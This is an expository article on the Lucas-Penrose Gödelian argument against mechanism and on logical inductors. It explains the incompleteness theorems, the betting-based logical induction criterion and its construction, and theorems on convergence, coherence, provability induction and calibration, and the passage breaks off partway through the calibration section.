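# Logical inductors' beliefs about their own consistency and their own future beliefs

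## What does the Gödelian argument say a machine cannot know about itself?

In the philosophy of mind, the Gödelian argument is an argument that the human mind is not a machine. It starts from two theorems about the limits of formal proof that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Its key premise is that a mathematician can recognise that her own reasoning is consistent, but a machine cannot recognise this about itself. The philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the argument its best-known form in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in books published in 1989 and 1994. Much has been written about it, partly because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains, the argument would refute the influential view that the mind is a computer if it succeeded.

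Logical induction is much newer and concerns belief rather than proof. A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as proofs come in. Some of those sentences are about the inductor's own axioms and probabilities, so there are theorems about what this kind of machine ends up believing about itself. Whether these theorems bear on the arguments of Lucas and Penrose depends on exactly what the two men think a machine cannot do, which takes a little logic to state.

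### Theories, proofs and programs

A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. There may be infinitely many axioms, but a program must be able to list them. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a rule, and its last sentence is a theorem. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can also list every theorem by working through all possible proofs. The letter Γ will stand for such a theory.

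The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms cover the basic behaviour of zero, the successor (the next number), addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction for every property that a formula of the language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

Γ is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. It is *sound* if all its theorems about the natural numbers are true. A sound theory must be consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory need not be sound. A sentence is *independent* of Γ if Γ neither proves nor refutes it.

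The language of PA has terms only for numbers, but Gödel found a way to express facts about proofs in it. He assigned a code number to every symbol and used these to build code numbers for formulas and whole proofs. Being a proof of a given formula then becomes a relation between two numbers. A program can check this relation, and PA is strong enough to settle each particular case of it correctly. The relation can be used to write a formula Prov(φ), which states that some number codes a proof of φ in Γ, and a sentence Con(Γ), which states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Γ. Runs of programs can be coded in the same way, because the record of a finished run is also a finite object. A sentence of arithmetic can therefore state that a particular program halts on a particular input, or that it assigns a particular sentence a probability above one half on day 100.

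If a program halts, PA proves that it halts, because the record of the run can be checked, but if a program never halts, PA may or may not prove that. Con(Γ) is a claim that a program never halts, because it says that a search through all proofs from Γ will never find a contradiction. The search would reach any contradiction after finitely many steps, but if there is none, no finite amount of searching will show it.

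### Gödel's two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem states that every consistent theory with enough arithmetic has an independent sentence. (Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.) The second theorem states that if Γ is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, then Γ does not prove Con(Γ). PA has enough arithmetic for both theorems.

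The proof of the second incompleteness theorem is short if we accept one laborious step without deriving it. This version follows the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, with Γ standing for PA or a stronger theory.

1. A general construction, the diagonal lemma, yields a sentence G for which Γ proves "G if and only if not Prov(G)". Logicians call G the Gödel sentence of Γ.
2. Suppose Γ proved G. That proof would have a code number, and Γ could verify it, so Γ would also prove Prov(G). By step 1, Γ would then prove not-G as well. So if Γ is consistent, it does not prove G.
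3. Step 2 is elementary reasoning about proofs, and Γ is strong enough to reproduce it. So Γ proves "if Con(Γ), then not Prov(G)", and therefore, by step 1, "if Con(Γ), then G".
4. Suppose now that Γ proved Con(Γ). By step 3 it would prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

Step 3 is the laborious one. It needs three facts about Prov: whenever Γ proves φ, Γ proves Prov(φ); Γ proves that if an implication and its antecedent are provable, so is the consequent; and Γ proves that whatever is provable is provably provable. For PA, the last of these takes about a dozen pages. (The same three facts give Löb's theorem, a relative of the second theorem that limits how far a theory can endorse its own proofs.)

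None of this shows that the consistency of PA is unknowable, or even unprovable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* cautions, the second theorem concerns derivability within one formal system, and leaves open whether some other argument establishes that the system is consistent. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) describes a hierarchy of such arguments that Gödel had in mind: second-order arithmetic (where one can also quantify over properties of numbers) proves Con(PA), third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on. But anyone who doubts PA has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger theory used to prove its consistency.

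Even without Gödel's theorem, nobody could learn whether Γ is consistent from a proof of Con(Γ) in Γ, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency. So any good reason to think PA is consistent must be something other than a proof in PA.

### A consistent theory with a false axiom

If PA is consistent, then so is the theory formed by adding the axiom not-Con(PA), which states that PA is inconsistent. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA could prove the axiom's negation, Con(PA), by *reductio*, but a consistent PA does not prove Con(PA).

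Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent theory with a false axiom. The theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but for each particular number, it also proves that the number does not code such a proof. No two of these theorems formally contradict each other, and a search for a contradiction will never end. Since any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in the larger theory, the larger theory also falsely proves that it is itself inconsistent.

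A machine that forms opinions about its own axioms could come to believe that PA is inconsistent and hold that belief forever without finding a proof that refutes it. Avoiding contradiction is therefore too weak a test of whether a machine's beliefs about itself are good.

This theory, however, can be wrong about whether a program halts only by proving that it halts when it doesn't. Its false axiom is that a certain search halts. If a consistent extension of PA proves that a program never halts, the program really never halts, because if it did, PA would prove that it halts and the extension would be inconsistent. Consistency therefore guarantees the truth of any claim the theory proves of this kind, which is why Lucas can work with consistency and Penrose with soundness and still make nearly the same argument.

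### Lucas's argument

Lucas (2003), in the retrospect *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, recalled writing the original paper in the wake of Alan Turing's 1950 article on machine intelligence, with the aim of showing that minds are not Turing machines (Turing's idealised computers, with unlimited memory). The argument in Lucas (1961), *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, comes to this:

1. A machine works by a finite set of definite rules, so the arithmetical statements that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal theory Γ.
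2. If Γ is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, Γ does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
3. A human mathematician can recognise that Γ is consistent.
4. Anyone who recognises that Γ is consistent can follow Gödel's reasoning to the conclusion that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can produce as true a statement that the machine cannot. This holds whichever machine one picks, and no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

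A mechanist could respond by giving the machine G as a new axiom. Lucas replies that this produces a different machine, which has its own Gödel sentence, and that the same is true of a machine with a built-in routine for adding Gödel sentences without end. In his argument, the mechanist must first specify a machine, and Lucas then looks for something that machine cannot do.

Premise 3 is the weak point, and Lucas saw this. Gödel's theorem shows only that if Γ is consistent, then G is true and unprovable. To assert G outright, one has to be able to say that Γ is consistent, and Lucas admits that "there is no absolute proof of this". The difficulty is greater when the machine is meant to model the mathematician herself, because she then has to recognise her own consistency. *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that she would also have to know that Γ describes her correctly. General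 confidence that her beliefs are consistent would not tell her which Gödel sentence to assert.

Lucas still defends the premise. He argues that people do contradict themselves but correct these lapses when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would go on to assert anything. People can also resolve to eliminate contradictions wherever they appear. Finally, he appeals to informal arguments for consistency, which he thinks no formal system can fully capture. He concludes that it is "both proper and reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency", and that a consistent machine cannot assert its own.

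Carl Hempel and Hartley Rogers had argued to Lucas that a fair model of the mind must allow for non-deductive inferences. Rogers suggested a machine that would sometimes adopt unproved statements as axioms and drop them if they led to contradiction. Lucas objected that this machine might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence, which would never lead to a contradiction. The machine would then be consistent but unsound, much like PA with not-Con(PA) added. He also objected that if the machine chose its new axioms by a definite rule, one could treat the rule as part of the system and find a Gödel sentence for the whole.

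The first objection is serious, and any proposal of this type has to answer it. The second is weaker. Lucas himself says it requires a program that can list the added sentences. If a machine can withdraw its assertions, a program can still list everything the machine ever asserts, but that list may contain contradictions, in which case Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. The assertions the machine never withdraws may well be consistent, but there may be no program that lists them.

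### Penrose's first argument

Penrose's argument in chapter 2 of *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) uses programs instead of formal theories. Let C_q(n) be the computation that the qth program carries out on the number n.

1. Suppose that a program A captures every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never halts. Given q and n, A halts only if it has established that C_q(n) never halts.
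2. Suppose that A is sound, so that when A halts on q and n, C_q(n) really does run for ever.
3. Run A with both inputs equal to n. This is a computation on the single number n, so it appears somewhere in the list of programs, say in place k. Hence C_k(n) is the same computation as A(n, n), and C_k(k) is the same computation as A(k, k).
4. If A(k, k) halted, then by soundness C_k(k) would never halt. But they are one computation. So it never halts, and A never reports the fact.
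5. Mathematicians who know what A is, and know that it is sound, can follow steps 2 to 4 and so establish that C_k(k) never halts.
6. So A does not capture all their methods, contrary to the first supposition.

The argument implies only that mathematicians do not find mathematical truths by using an algorithm they know to be sound. Chalmers (1995), reviewing Penrose's book in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepted this conclusion about "knowably sound" systems but observed that we could still be a sound system without being able to tell. Penrose argued that this possibility is not credible, in part through a second argument that does not start from known soundness.

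Both men's arguments require that a mathematician can recognise that her own methods are consistent, or sound, and that a machine in her position could not. Gödel's theorems support at most the claim about machines.

### What "recognise" could mean

If "know" means *prove*, the claim about machines is the second incompleteness theorem: no consistent theory of the relevant kind proves its own consistency. But there is no evidence that mathematicians do any better in this sense. If they are allowed stronger axioms, a machine can have those axioms too, and the same question arises about the consistency of the stronger axioms.

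"Know" may mean *know with certainty*, which was Gödel's own concern. In a 1951 lecture he argued that nobody can consistently claim both to perceive with mathematical certainty that a given set of axioms is correct and to believe that it contains all of mathematics. Anyone who knows the axioms are correct also knows they are consistent, a mathematical fact the axioms do not prove. Koellner restates the reasoning for an idealised mind whose knowledge contains only truths, includes every truth of logic and is closed under deduction. If everything such a mind can know is exactly what a set of axioms Γ proves, then it does not know that Γ is correct. Gödel allowed that a finite rule might produce everything we find evident, in which case we could never know "with mathematical certainty" that everything it produces is correct. Lucas's conclusion also requires that we do have this certainty about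 ourselves, which the theorems do not establish.

"Know" may also mean *believe with good reason*, that is, hold a proposition with high confidence and on good grounds while remaining ready to give it up. Most people would say they are in this position about PA. Lucas describes the same position when he defends the mind. He grants that arithmetic might one day turn out to be inconsistent, and says that we should then recast it. Meanwhile, we have a system that is consistent to the best of our knowledge and belief.

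Lucas therefore treats the mind and the machine unequally. He allows the mind to assert its own consistency based on informal reasons and a resolve to correct mistakes, but he doesn't allow the machine to do so because it cannot prove the statement. This follows only if a machine can accept a sentence solely by proving it, as premise 1 assumes. Lucas partly answers this objection by holding that the informal reasons cannot be completely formalised. But that is a claim about what procedures can do, and a procedure that arrived at a well-founded belief in its own consistency would count against it. Gödel's theorems do not rule out such a procedure, since they do not deal with degrees of belief.

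### Turing's alternative to infallibility

In a lecture of February 1947, reprinted in Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004), Turing had already objected to holding machines to a stricter standard than mathematicians. He imagined a critic of intelligent machinery arguing that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort all the provable formulas from the unprovable ones. A machine built for the task must therefore sometimes give no answer, the critic says, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods and should eventually succeed. Turing thought this comparison unfair, because mathematicians make blunders while trying out new methods and we forgive them. If we also allow the machine occasional wrong answers, the theorems no longer count against it. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems do not show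 how intelligent a machine can be if it does not claim to be infallible.

Gödel's theorem seems to remain relevant to machines that can make mistakes, although Andrew Hodges, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, concludes otherwise. Lucas insisted that a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results, and he is right if the machine's settled output is a consistent list of theorems. Nor is allowing mistakes enough to let a machine recognise that Γ is consistent, since a machine that asserts sentences by tossing a coin will assert Con(Γ) half the time without recognising anything.

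Turing's remark suggests a better proposal, which is to replace proof with graded, revisable belief. The machine gives every sentence, including Con(Γ), a number between 0 and 1 and changes the numbers as it learns more. It can then be confident of its own consistency without claiming to have proved it. For this confidence to count as recognition, some standard must separate well-founded numbers from lucky ones. The standard must also constrain the numbers for sentences that no proof will ever settle, or the machine could just as well be confident of not-Con(Γ). Turing got as far as the general idea. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, written in about 1951 and published in 1996, he predicted machines that would make mistakes but whose output would on the whole deserve about as much attention as a human mind's. He wrote that the content of the prediction lay in the greater frequency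 of true statements, and he did not think that it could be made exact.

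## What is a logical inductor?

A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns credences to mathematical sentences and meets an exact standard for well-founded credences, defined in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The standard is that if each credence is a price at which anyone may bet, no betting strategy that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited money without risking unlimited losses.

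Probability theory already has rules for credences, and those rules can also be justified in terms of betting. But they require certainty about everything provable.

### Doubt about a provable sentence

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give φ a credence of about 1/10, but this violates the laws of probability, which require a credence of 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. One of those laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then φ is a theorem. Every sentence implies a theorem, so "1+1=2" implies φ, and φ must be at least as probable as "1+1=2", which has probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applied to the negation of φ gives φ probability 0.

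This kind of doubt is called *logical uncertainty*. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast it with doubt about empirical facts by imagining a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and then only an observation can help. Or we might be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we haven't done the calculation ourselves. We could remove that doubt by thinking longer.

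Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that credences in the sentences of PA are *coherent*, meaning they obey the usual laws of probability, exactly when they come from a probability distribution over the models of PA, the mathematical structures in which all its axioms hold. Some models make Con(PA) true and others make it false, so a coherent credence in Con(PA) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. All models agree about the digits of π, so coherent credences leave no uncertainty about them. Probability theory therefore allows doubt about the consistency of PA, but only for someone who already knows every theorem of PA.

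The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the law about implication until somebody proves the implication, but this leaves open what the credence should be in the meantime.

The second obstacle is that no program can compute coherent credences for PA. If one could, we could use it to separate the theorems of PA, which would have credence near 1, from the sentences PA refutes, which would have credence near 0. Logicians have proved that no program can do this. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that credences that give 1 to every truth of arithmetic are so complex that no formula of arithmetic defines them. If the credences need only respect provability, some formula can define them, but they are still uncomputable. A program can at most produce credences that approach coherence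 over time.

### Theorems, prices and traders

A logical inductor works in days, and on day n it has access to a finite list D_n of theorems of Γ. The *deductive process* is the program that produces these lists, each of which contains the one before. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears, though some take a very long time.

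On day n the inductor gives each sentence φ a rational number P_n(φ) between 0 and 1. This number is both its credence in φ and the price in dollars of one share of φ, which is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Anyone may buy or sell at this price. A seller receives the price immediately and owes 1 dollar if φ is true.

The shares need a value before the truth is known, and many sentences will never be proved or disproved. The definition therefore considers every possibility that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D_n true. Early on, there are plausible worlds in which 1+1 is not 2, because ruling them out takes some deduction.

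A *trader* is a strategy that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy and sell. Garrabrant and colleagues give this example of one day's orders:

| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares |
| 1+1≠2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share |

The purchase costs 3.60 dollars and the sales bring in 1.13, so the trader pays a net 2.47 dollars. If 1+1=2 and Goldbach's conjecture is false, the shares are worth 4 dollars and the trader is 1.53 dollars ahead. If both are true, the trader owes a dollar on Goldbach and is 0.53 dollars ahead. But until "1+1=2" appears on the list, it is false in some plausible worlds. In the worst of these, the trader has four worthless shares, owes 4 dollars and is 6.47 dollars down. These figures are the trader's *plausible net worth*, which ranges from −6.47 to 1.53 dollars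 before the theorem appears and from 0.53 to 1.53 afterwards.

A trader *exploits* the prices if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. This means the trader never risks losing more than some fixed amount, but its possible gains are unlimited.

### Two ways to lose money without end

Suppose an inductor prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the theorem appears on the list on day 101. By day 100 the trader has spent 50 dollars, and all its shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, so its net worth could be as low as −50 dollars. From day 101 each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader is 50 cents ahead on every share. Its gain reaches 500 dollars on day 1,000 and keeps growing. The trader exploits these prices because its net worth never falls below −50 dollars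 and has no upper limit.

For the other example, let φ and ψ be sentences such that Γ proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither one alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending 5 dollars. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world. The shares are then worth at least 10 dollars, which puts the trader at least 5 dollars ahead. If the prices stay the same and the trader buys the same bundle every day, its guaranteed profit grows by 5 dollars a day, even though it never learns which sentence is true.

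This matters for self-knowledge because φ could be Con(PA) and ψ its negation. PA proves that one of them is true, but if PA is sound, it proves neither. A machine that priced them at 20 and 30 cents forever could be exploited, even though no proof in PA would ever show which price was too low.

The prices of Con(PA) and its negation have to add up to about a dollar, but nothing so far settles which should cost more. Suppose a trader buys Con(PA) every day at 50 cents. After n days, it is n/2 dollars ahead in the plausible worlds where Con(PA) is true and n/2 dollars behind in those where it is false. A consistent PA never proves Con(PA), so there are always plausible worlds where Con(PA) is false. The trader's possible losses therefore have no limit, and it does not count as exploiting the prices.

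### The criterion

A sequence of credences satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. When the deductive process lists the theorems of Γ, credences that meet the criterion form a logical inductor over Γ. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) reduces the criterion to the single condition that no polynomial-time trader can combine bounded risk with unbounded profit.

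The idea comes from an older argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that anyone with incoherent credences will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Ellery Eells objected that this demands too much of a thinker with limited powers of deduction, since a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the thinker doesn't can construct a Dutch book. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents its criterion as a weaker version of the demand. An inductor may lose money, including to a bookmaker who knows more, but it must not keep losing without limit to an efficient bookmaker whose own risk is limited.

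This should make credences accurate because a trader can exploit prices that persistently fail to reflect a mathematical pattern that a fast program can detect. An inductor must therefore learn every such pattern eventually. Each proof below uses this idea to construct a particular trader.

### Why orders must change gradually

The inductor's prices on day n have to account for the traders' orders, which themselves depend on those prices. This circularity could leave some sentences with no acceptable price. Gödel's diagonal lemma yields a sentence χ that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader could buy χ at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price. If the price is 49 cents, χ is true, and the trader pays 49 cents for a share worth a dollar. If the price is 50 cents, χ is false, and the trader receives 50 cents for a worthless share. The inductor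 loses at least 50 cents on each share wherever it sets the price.

Garrabrant and colleagues remove the problem by requiring that the number of shares a trader orders be a continuous function of the prices, so that a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the order. The trader might buy a full share at 49 cents, half a share at 49.5, nothing at 50, and sell a full share at 51. There is now a price at which it doesn't trade. In general, if a continuous strategy buys a sentence at one price and sells it at another, there is a price in between where it does neither. One can think of traders as reading prices with limited precision, so that they can't react to arbitrarily small differences. (Formally, they must build their orders from past and present prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and a version of division that never divides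 by anything less than 1.)

Sentences like χ are also the reason traders must have limited running time. The inductor's prices are computable, so a trader with enough time could work out the price of χ beforehand and place a fixed order to buy or sell, whichever wins. The continuity requirement would allow this order because it doesn't vary with the price. The trader could then exploit the inductor by repeating the bet on a new sentence of this type after each payout. So no computable prices are safe from every computable trader, and the criterion has to limit traders' running time. Polynomial time is a convenient limit but not the only one. Limiting traders to linear time would give a faster but less capable inductor.

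### How to construct one

A program that satisfies the criterion must avoid exploitation by every one of infinitely many efficient traders, so it is not obvious that such a program exists. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one does, for any deductive process, by describing an algorithm with three components.

MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader. The trader's strategy for the day involves only a finite number k of sentences, so their prices form a point in the k-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1. A price adjustment rule adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then caps the result at 1 and raises it to 0 if it is negative. This rule is continuous, because the trader's orders are, and it maps the cube to itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that some point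 in the cube is unchanged by the rule. At that point, the trader either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at a price of 1, or sells it at a price of 0, and it can't profit from any of these in any world.

When there is only one sentence to trade and a trader buys 10 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p, the only fixed point is 60 cents, where the trader orders nothing. If the trader instead buys one share whatever the price, the fixed point is 1 dollar.

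A fixed point may have irrational coordinates, so MarketMaker searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n in any world. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1, the trader's total gain never exceeds one dollar.

The remaining task is to combine all efficient traders into one. Before their orders are added together, Budgeter limits each trader's losses, because one trader's unlimited losses could otherwise cancel out another's winnings. Given a trader and a budget of b dollars, Budgeter scales down the trader's orders so that the trader's net worth never falls below −b in any plausible world. If the trader would never have lost that much, Budgeter leaves its orders unchanged. A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so it still exploits the market when its budget is large enough.

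TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one. To list them, it takes every pair of a program and a polynomial, and runs the program for no more steps than the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears in this list. Starting on day k, TradingFirm includes the kth trader once for every whole-number budget b, with its orders multiplied by 2^−(k+b). It uses every budget because there is no way to tell which one a given trader requires. The weights are small enough that all the other traders together can lose the firm at most 2 dollars. So if any one trader exploits the prices, the firm does too, with the same winnings on a much smaller scale.

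Each day, the algorithm runs TradingFirm on the earlier prices to produce a combined strategy, then runs MarketMaker to find prices that leave this strategy with almost no profit. If some efficient trader exploited the resulting prices, TradingFirm's winnings would have no upper limit, but MarketMaker keeps them to at most a dollar. So no efficient trader exploits the prices, and the algorithm is a logical inductor.

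The algorithm does not need any understanding of arithmetic. It would satisfy the criterion even if the deductive process gave it only a stream of facts of the form "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true".

### Every credence settles down

The theorems about logical inductors hold for any credences that meet the criterion, not just those this algorithm produces. The most basic theorem is that, for each sentence φ, the credence P_n(φ) converges to a single number, P_∞(φ), as n grows.

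Suppose the price of φ didn't converge. Then there would be two levels, say 40 and 60 cents, such that the price drops below the lower one and rises above the higher one infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time the price drops below 40 cents and sell it when the price next passes 60, making at least 20 cents each time. The trader holds at most one share at once, so it never risks more than 40 cents, while its profits grow without limit. This trader would exploit the market, so a logical inductor's prices cannot behave this way.

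A full proof has to fix two problems with this sketch. First, switching suddenly from buying to selling breaks the continuity condition, so the trader in the full proof phases its orders in and out near the two price levels. Second, the trader has to keep track of its holdings. Otherwise it might buy 10 shares while the price is low, 100 the next time, and 1,000 the time after that, and its possible losses would have no limit even though every completed round made money.

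The argument does not depend on whether φ is true or whether Γ can prove or disprove it, so an inductor's credence in the consistency of its own axioms also converges to a definite value.

### The final credences are coherent

The limiting credences obey the laws of probability. The mathematician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough to guarantee this: theorems of Γ get credence 1, sentences that Γ refutes get 0, and if Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the credence in "φ or ψ" is the sum of the credences in φ and ψ.

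Suppose Γ proves φ but the price of φ settles at 90 cents. A trader can wait until φ is on the list and its price is close to the final value, then buy a share every day, making about 10 cents each time at no risk. A trader can profit in the same way by selling shares of a sentence that Γ refutes. For the condition on sums, suppose φ settles at 30 cents, ψ at 40 and "φ or ψ" at 60. A trader sells one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents and buys one share of "φ or ψ" for 60. If one of φ and ψ is true, the trader owes a dollar and receives a dollar, and if neither is true, it owes and receives nothing. It keeps the 10 cents in every case and can repeat the trade daily.

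No program can determine in general when a price has nearly stopped moving, but the trader doesn't need to compute its starting day. The criterion rules out exploitation by any efficient trader, including one with the right starting day written into its program.

The limiting credences thus describe a probability distribution over the consistent completions of Γ, each of which decides every sentence that Γ leaves open. The proof of the second incompleteness theorem showed that Γ proves "if Con(Γ), then G", where G is the Gödel sentence, so the limiting credence in G is at least as high as the limiting credence in Con(Γ). Lucas's mathematician infers the truth of G from the consistency of Γ, and an inductor's limiting credences conform to the same inference. But coherence alone would allow both credences to be as low as 1 per cent, so an argument against Lucas needs more than coherence.

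Coherence in the limit is also not very hard to achieve. Abram Demski published a computable procedure with this property in 2012. It is even easier to assign every theorem the right credence eventually. A procedure can give every sentence credence 0 and change it to 1 if it finds a proof. But this procedure never believes a sentence before it has a proof, so it is no more able than a theorem-prover to recognise its own consistency.

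### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

Logical inductors do better than this on any efficiently computable sequence of theorems. A sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is efficiently computable if a program can write out φ_n in time polynomial in n. The *provability induction* theorem states that if Γ proves every sentence in such a sequence, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If Γ refutes every sentence in the sequence, P_n(φ_n) approaches 0.

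Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes vastly longer to run with each larger input, and Γ can't prove in general that it never outputs anything else. For each particular n, Γ does prove that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, because it can check the record of the run. The sentence saying so takes almost no time to write. So from some day on, the inductor is nearly certain on day n of the sentence for input n, even though the run that would confirm it may be far from finished.

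Garrabrant and colleagues give another example, in which the gap between belief and proof can be made arbitrarily large. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The diagonal lemma gives sentences G(1), G(2), … such that Γ proves that G(n) is true exactly if G(n) has no proof of f(n) characters or fewer. If G(n) had a proof that short, Γ could verify the proof and would also prove that G(n) is false, so a consistent Γ has no such proof. Γ can establish this by checking every proof up to that length, and this proves G(n). The shortest proof of G(n) is therefore longer than f(n) characters, yet the inductor becomes confident of G(n) by about day n.

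The theorem's proof uses a simple trader. Suppose the price of φ_n on day n is below 90 cents infinitely often. The trader buys one share at such a price, then waits until the deductive process has confirmed the sentence and the share is worth a dollar. It has then gained at least 10 cents, and it buys the next sentence in the sequence that sells for less than 90 cents. Some proofs may take a very long time, and the trader will miss many bargains while it waits, but there are always more to come. It never holds more than one unconfirmed share, so it never has more than 90 cents at stake, and its profits grow without limit. An inductor must therefore eventually price these theorems at 90 cents or more, and the same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below a dollar.

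The trader has to be efficient, but the deductive process may be extremely slow, so the trader spends only a limited number of steps each day checking whether its share has paid out. It may detect the proof long after it appears, but that only delays the next purchase.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one before he could prove it. Their result applies to any sequence of theorems that a fast program can generate, even if the inductor can't identify a reliable source for them. A related result shows that, for large n, the credence in φ_n also stays near 1 on every day after day n.

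The digits of π are different, because no known fast program lists only the true statements about very distant digits. Before such a digit has been calculated, the inductor's credence in each possible value comes close to 1/10, provided that no efficient strategy can predict these digits better than chance.

### Computable but impractical

The algorithm can be written as a program, but it is impractical to run. Each day it has to run a growing collection of other programs, and it finds its prices by trying one list of rational numbers after another until one works. Nobody can direct it at a particular question. Its guarantees describe what happens eventually, and no computable formula gives, for every theorem, the day by which the algorithm's credence in it will be within a chosen distance of 1.

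Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, an ideal method that weighs every computable hypothesis but that no computer can carry out. They argue that Solomonoff's theory was still useful because practical methods in statistics and machine learning share its basic scheme of consulting many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones.

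Lucas cannot defend his conclusion by pointing to the slowness, because the Turing machines it covers have unlimited time. If a program can have well-founded confidence in its own consistency, then his claim that no machine can is false, even if the program takes longer than the age of the universe to reach its second day.

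## How good are its credences in sentences its axioms cannot decide?

An inductor's credences meet exact standards of accuracy on sentences that Γ eventually proves or refutes, though no comparable standard covers independent sentences. The limiting credence in an independent sentence must lie strictly between 0 and 1 and fit with the inductor's other credences, but one inductor can settle on 99 per cent and another on 1 per cent for the same sentence.

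### Late verdicts and missing verdicts

In 1944 the logician Reuben Goodstein described a rule that turns any starting number into a sequence of whole numbers. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and grows for so long that the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 120 million digits. Goodstein proved that all these sequences reach 0. His proof relies on a principle about infinite numbers that goes beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove the general statement. If PA is sound, it can't refute the statement either, because the statement is true, so Goodstein's theorem is independent of PA.

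For each particular starting number, however, PA does prove that the sequence reaches 0, because it can check the finished calculation.

People casually call a sentence "undecidable" both when its proof is too long for anyone to find and when it has no proof or disproof. The difference matters a great deal for a logical inductor. The deductive process eventually lists Goodstein's claim about any one starting number, and a trader who bought shares in that claim then profits. By provability induction, an inductor over PA is therefore nearly certain of the claim about starting number n by day n, once n is large enough. But the process never lists Goodstein's general statement or its negation, so a bet on the general statement never pays out.

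### Calibration on sentences that Γ settles

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the claims she gives an 80 per cent chance turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several calibration theorems about logical inductors. They all concern an efficiently computable sequence φ_1, φ_2, … in which Γ proves or refutes every sentence. A sentence scores 1 if Γ proves it and 0 if Γ refutes it.

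The *recurring calibration* theorem works as follows. Choose two rational numbers, say 0.79 and 0.81, and suppose that P_n(φ_n) lies between them on infinitely many days. Among the sentences from those days, keep track of the proportion that are theorems. If this proportion converges, it converges to a number from 0.79 to 0.81. If it doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. (The exact statement gives less weight to credences very near the two ends, so that the count varies continuously with the prices.)

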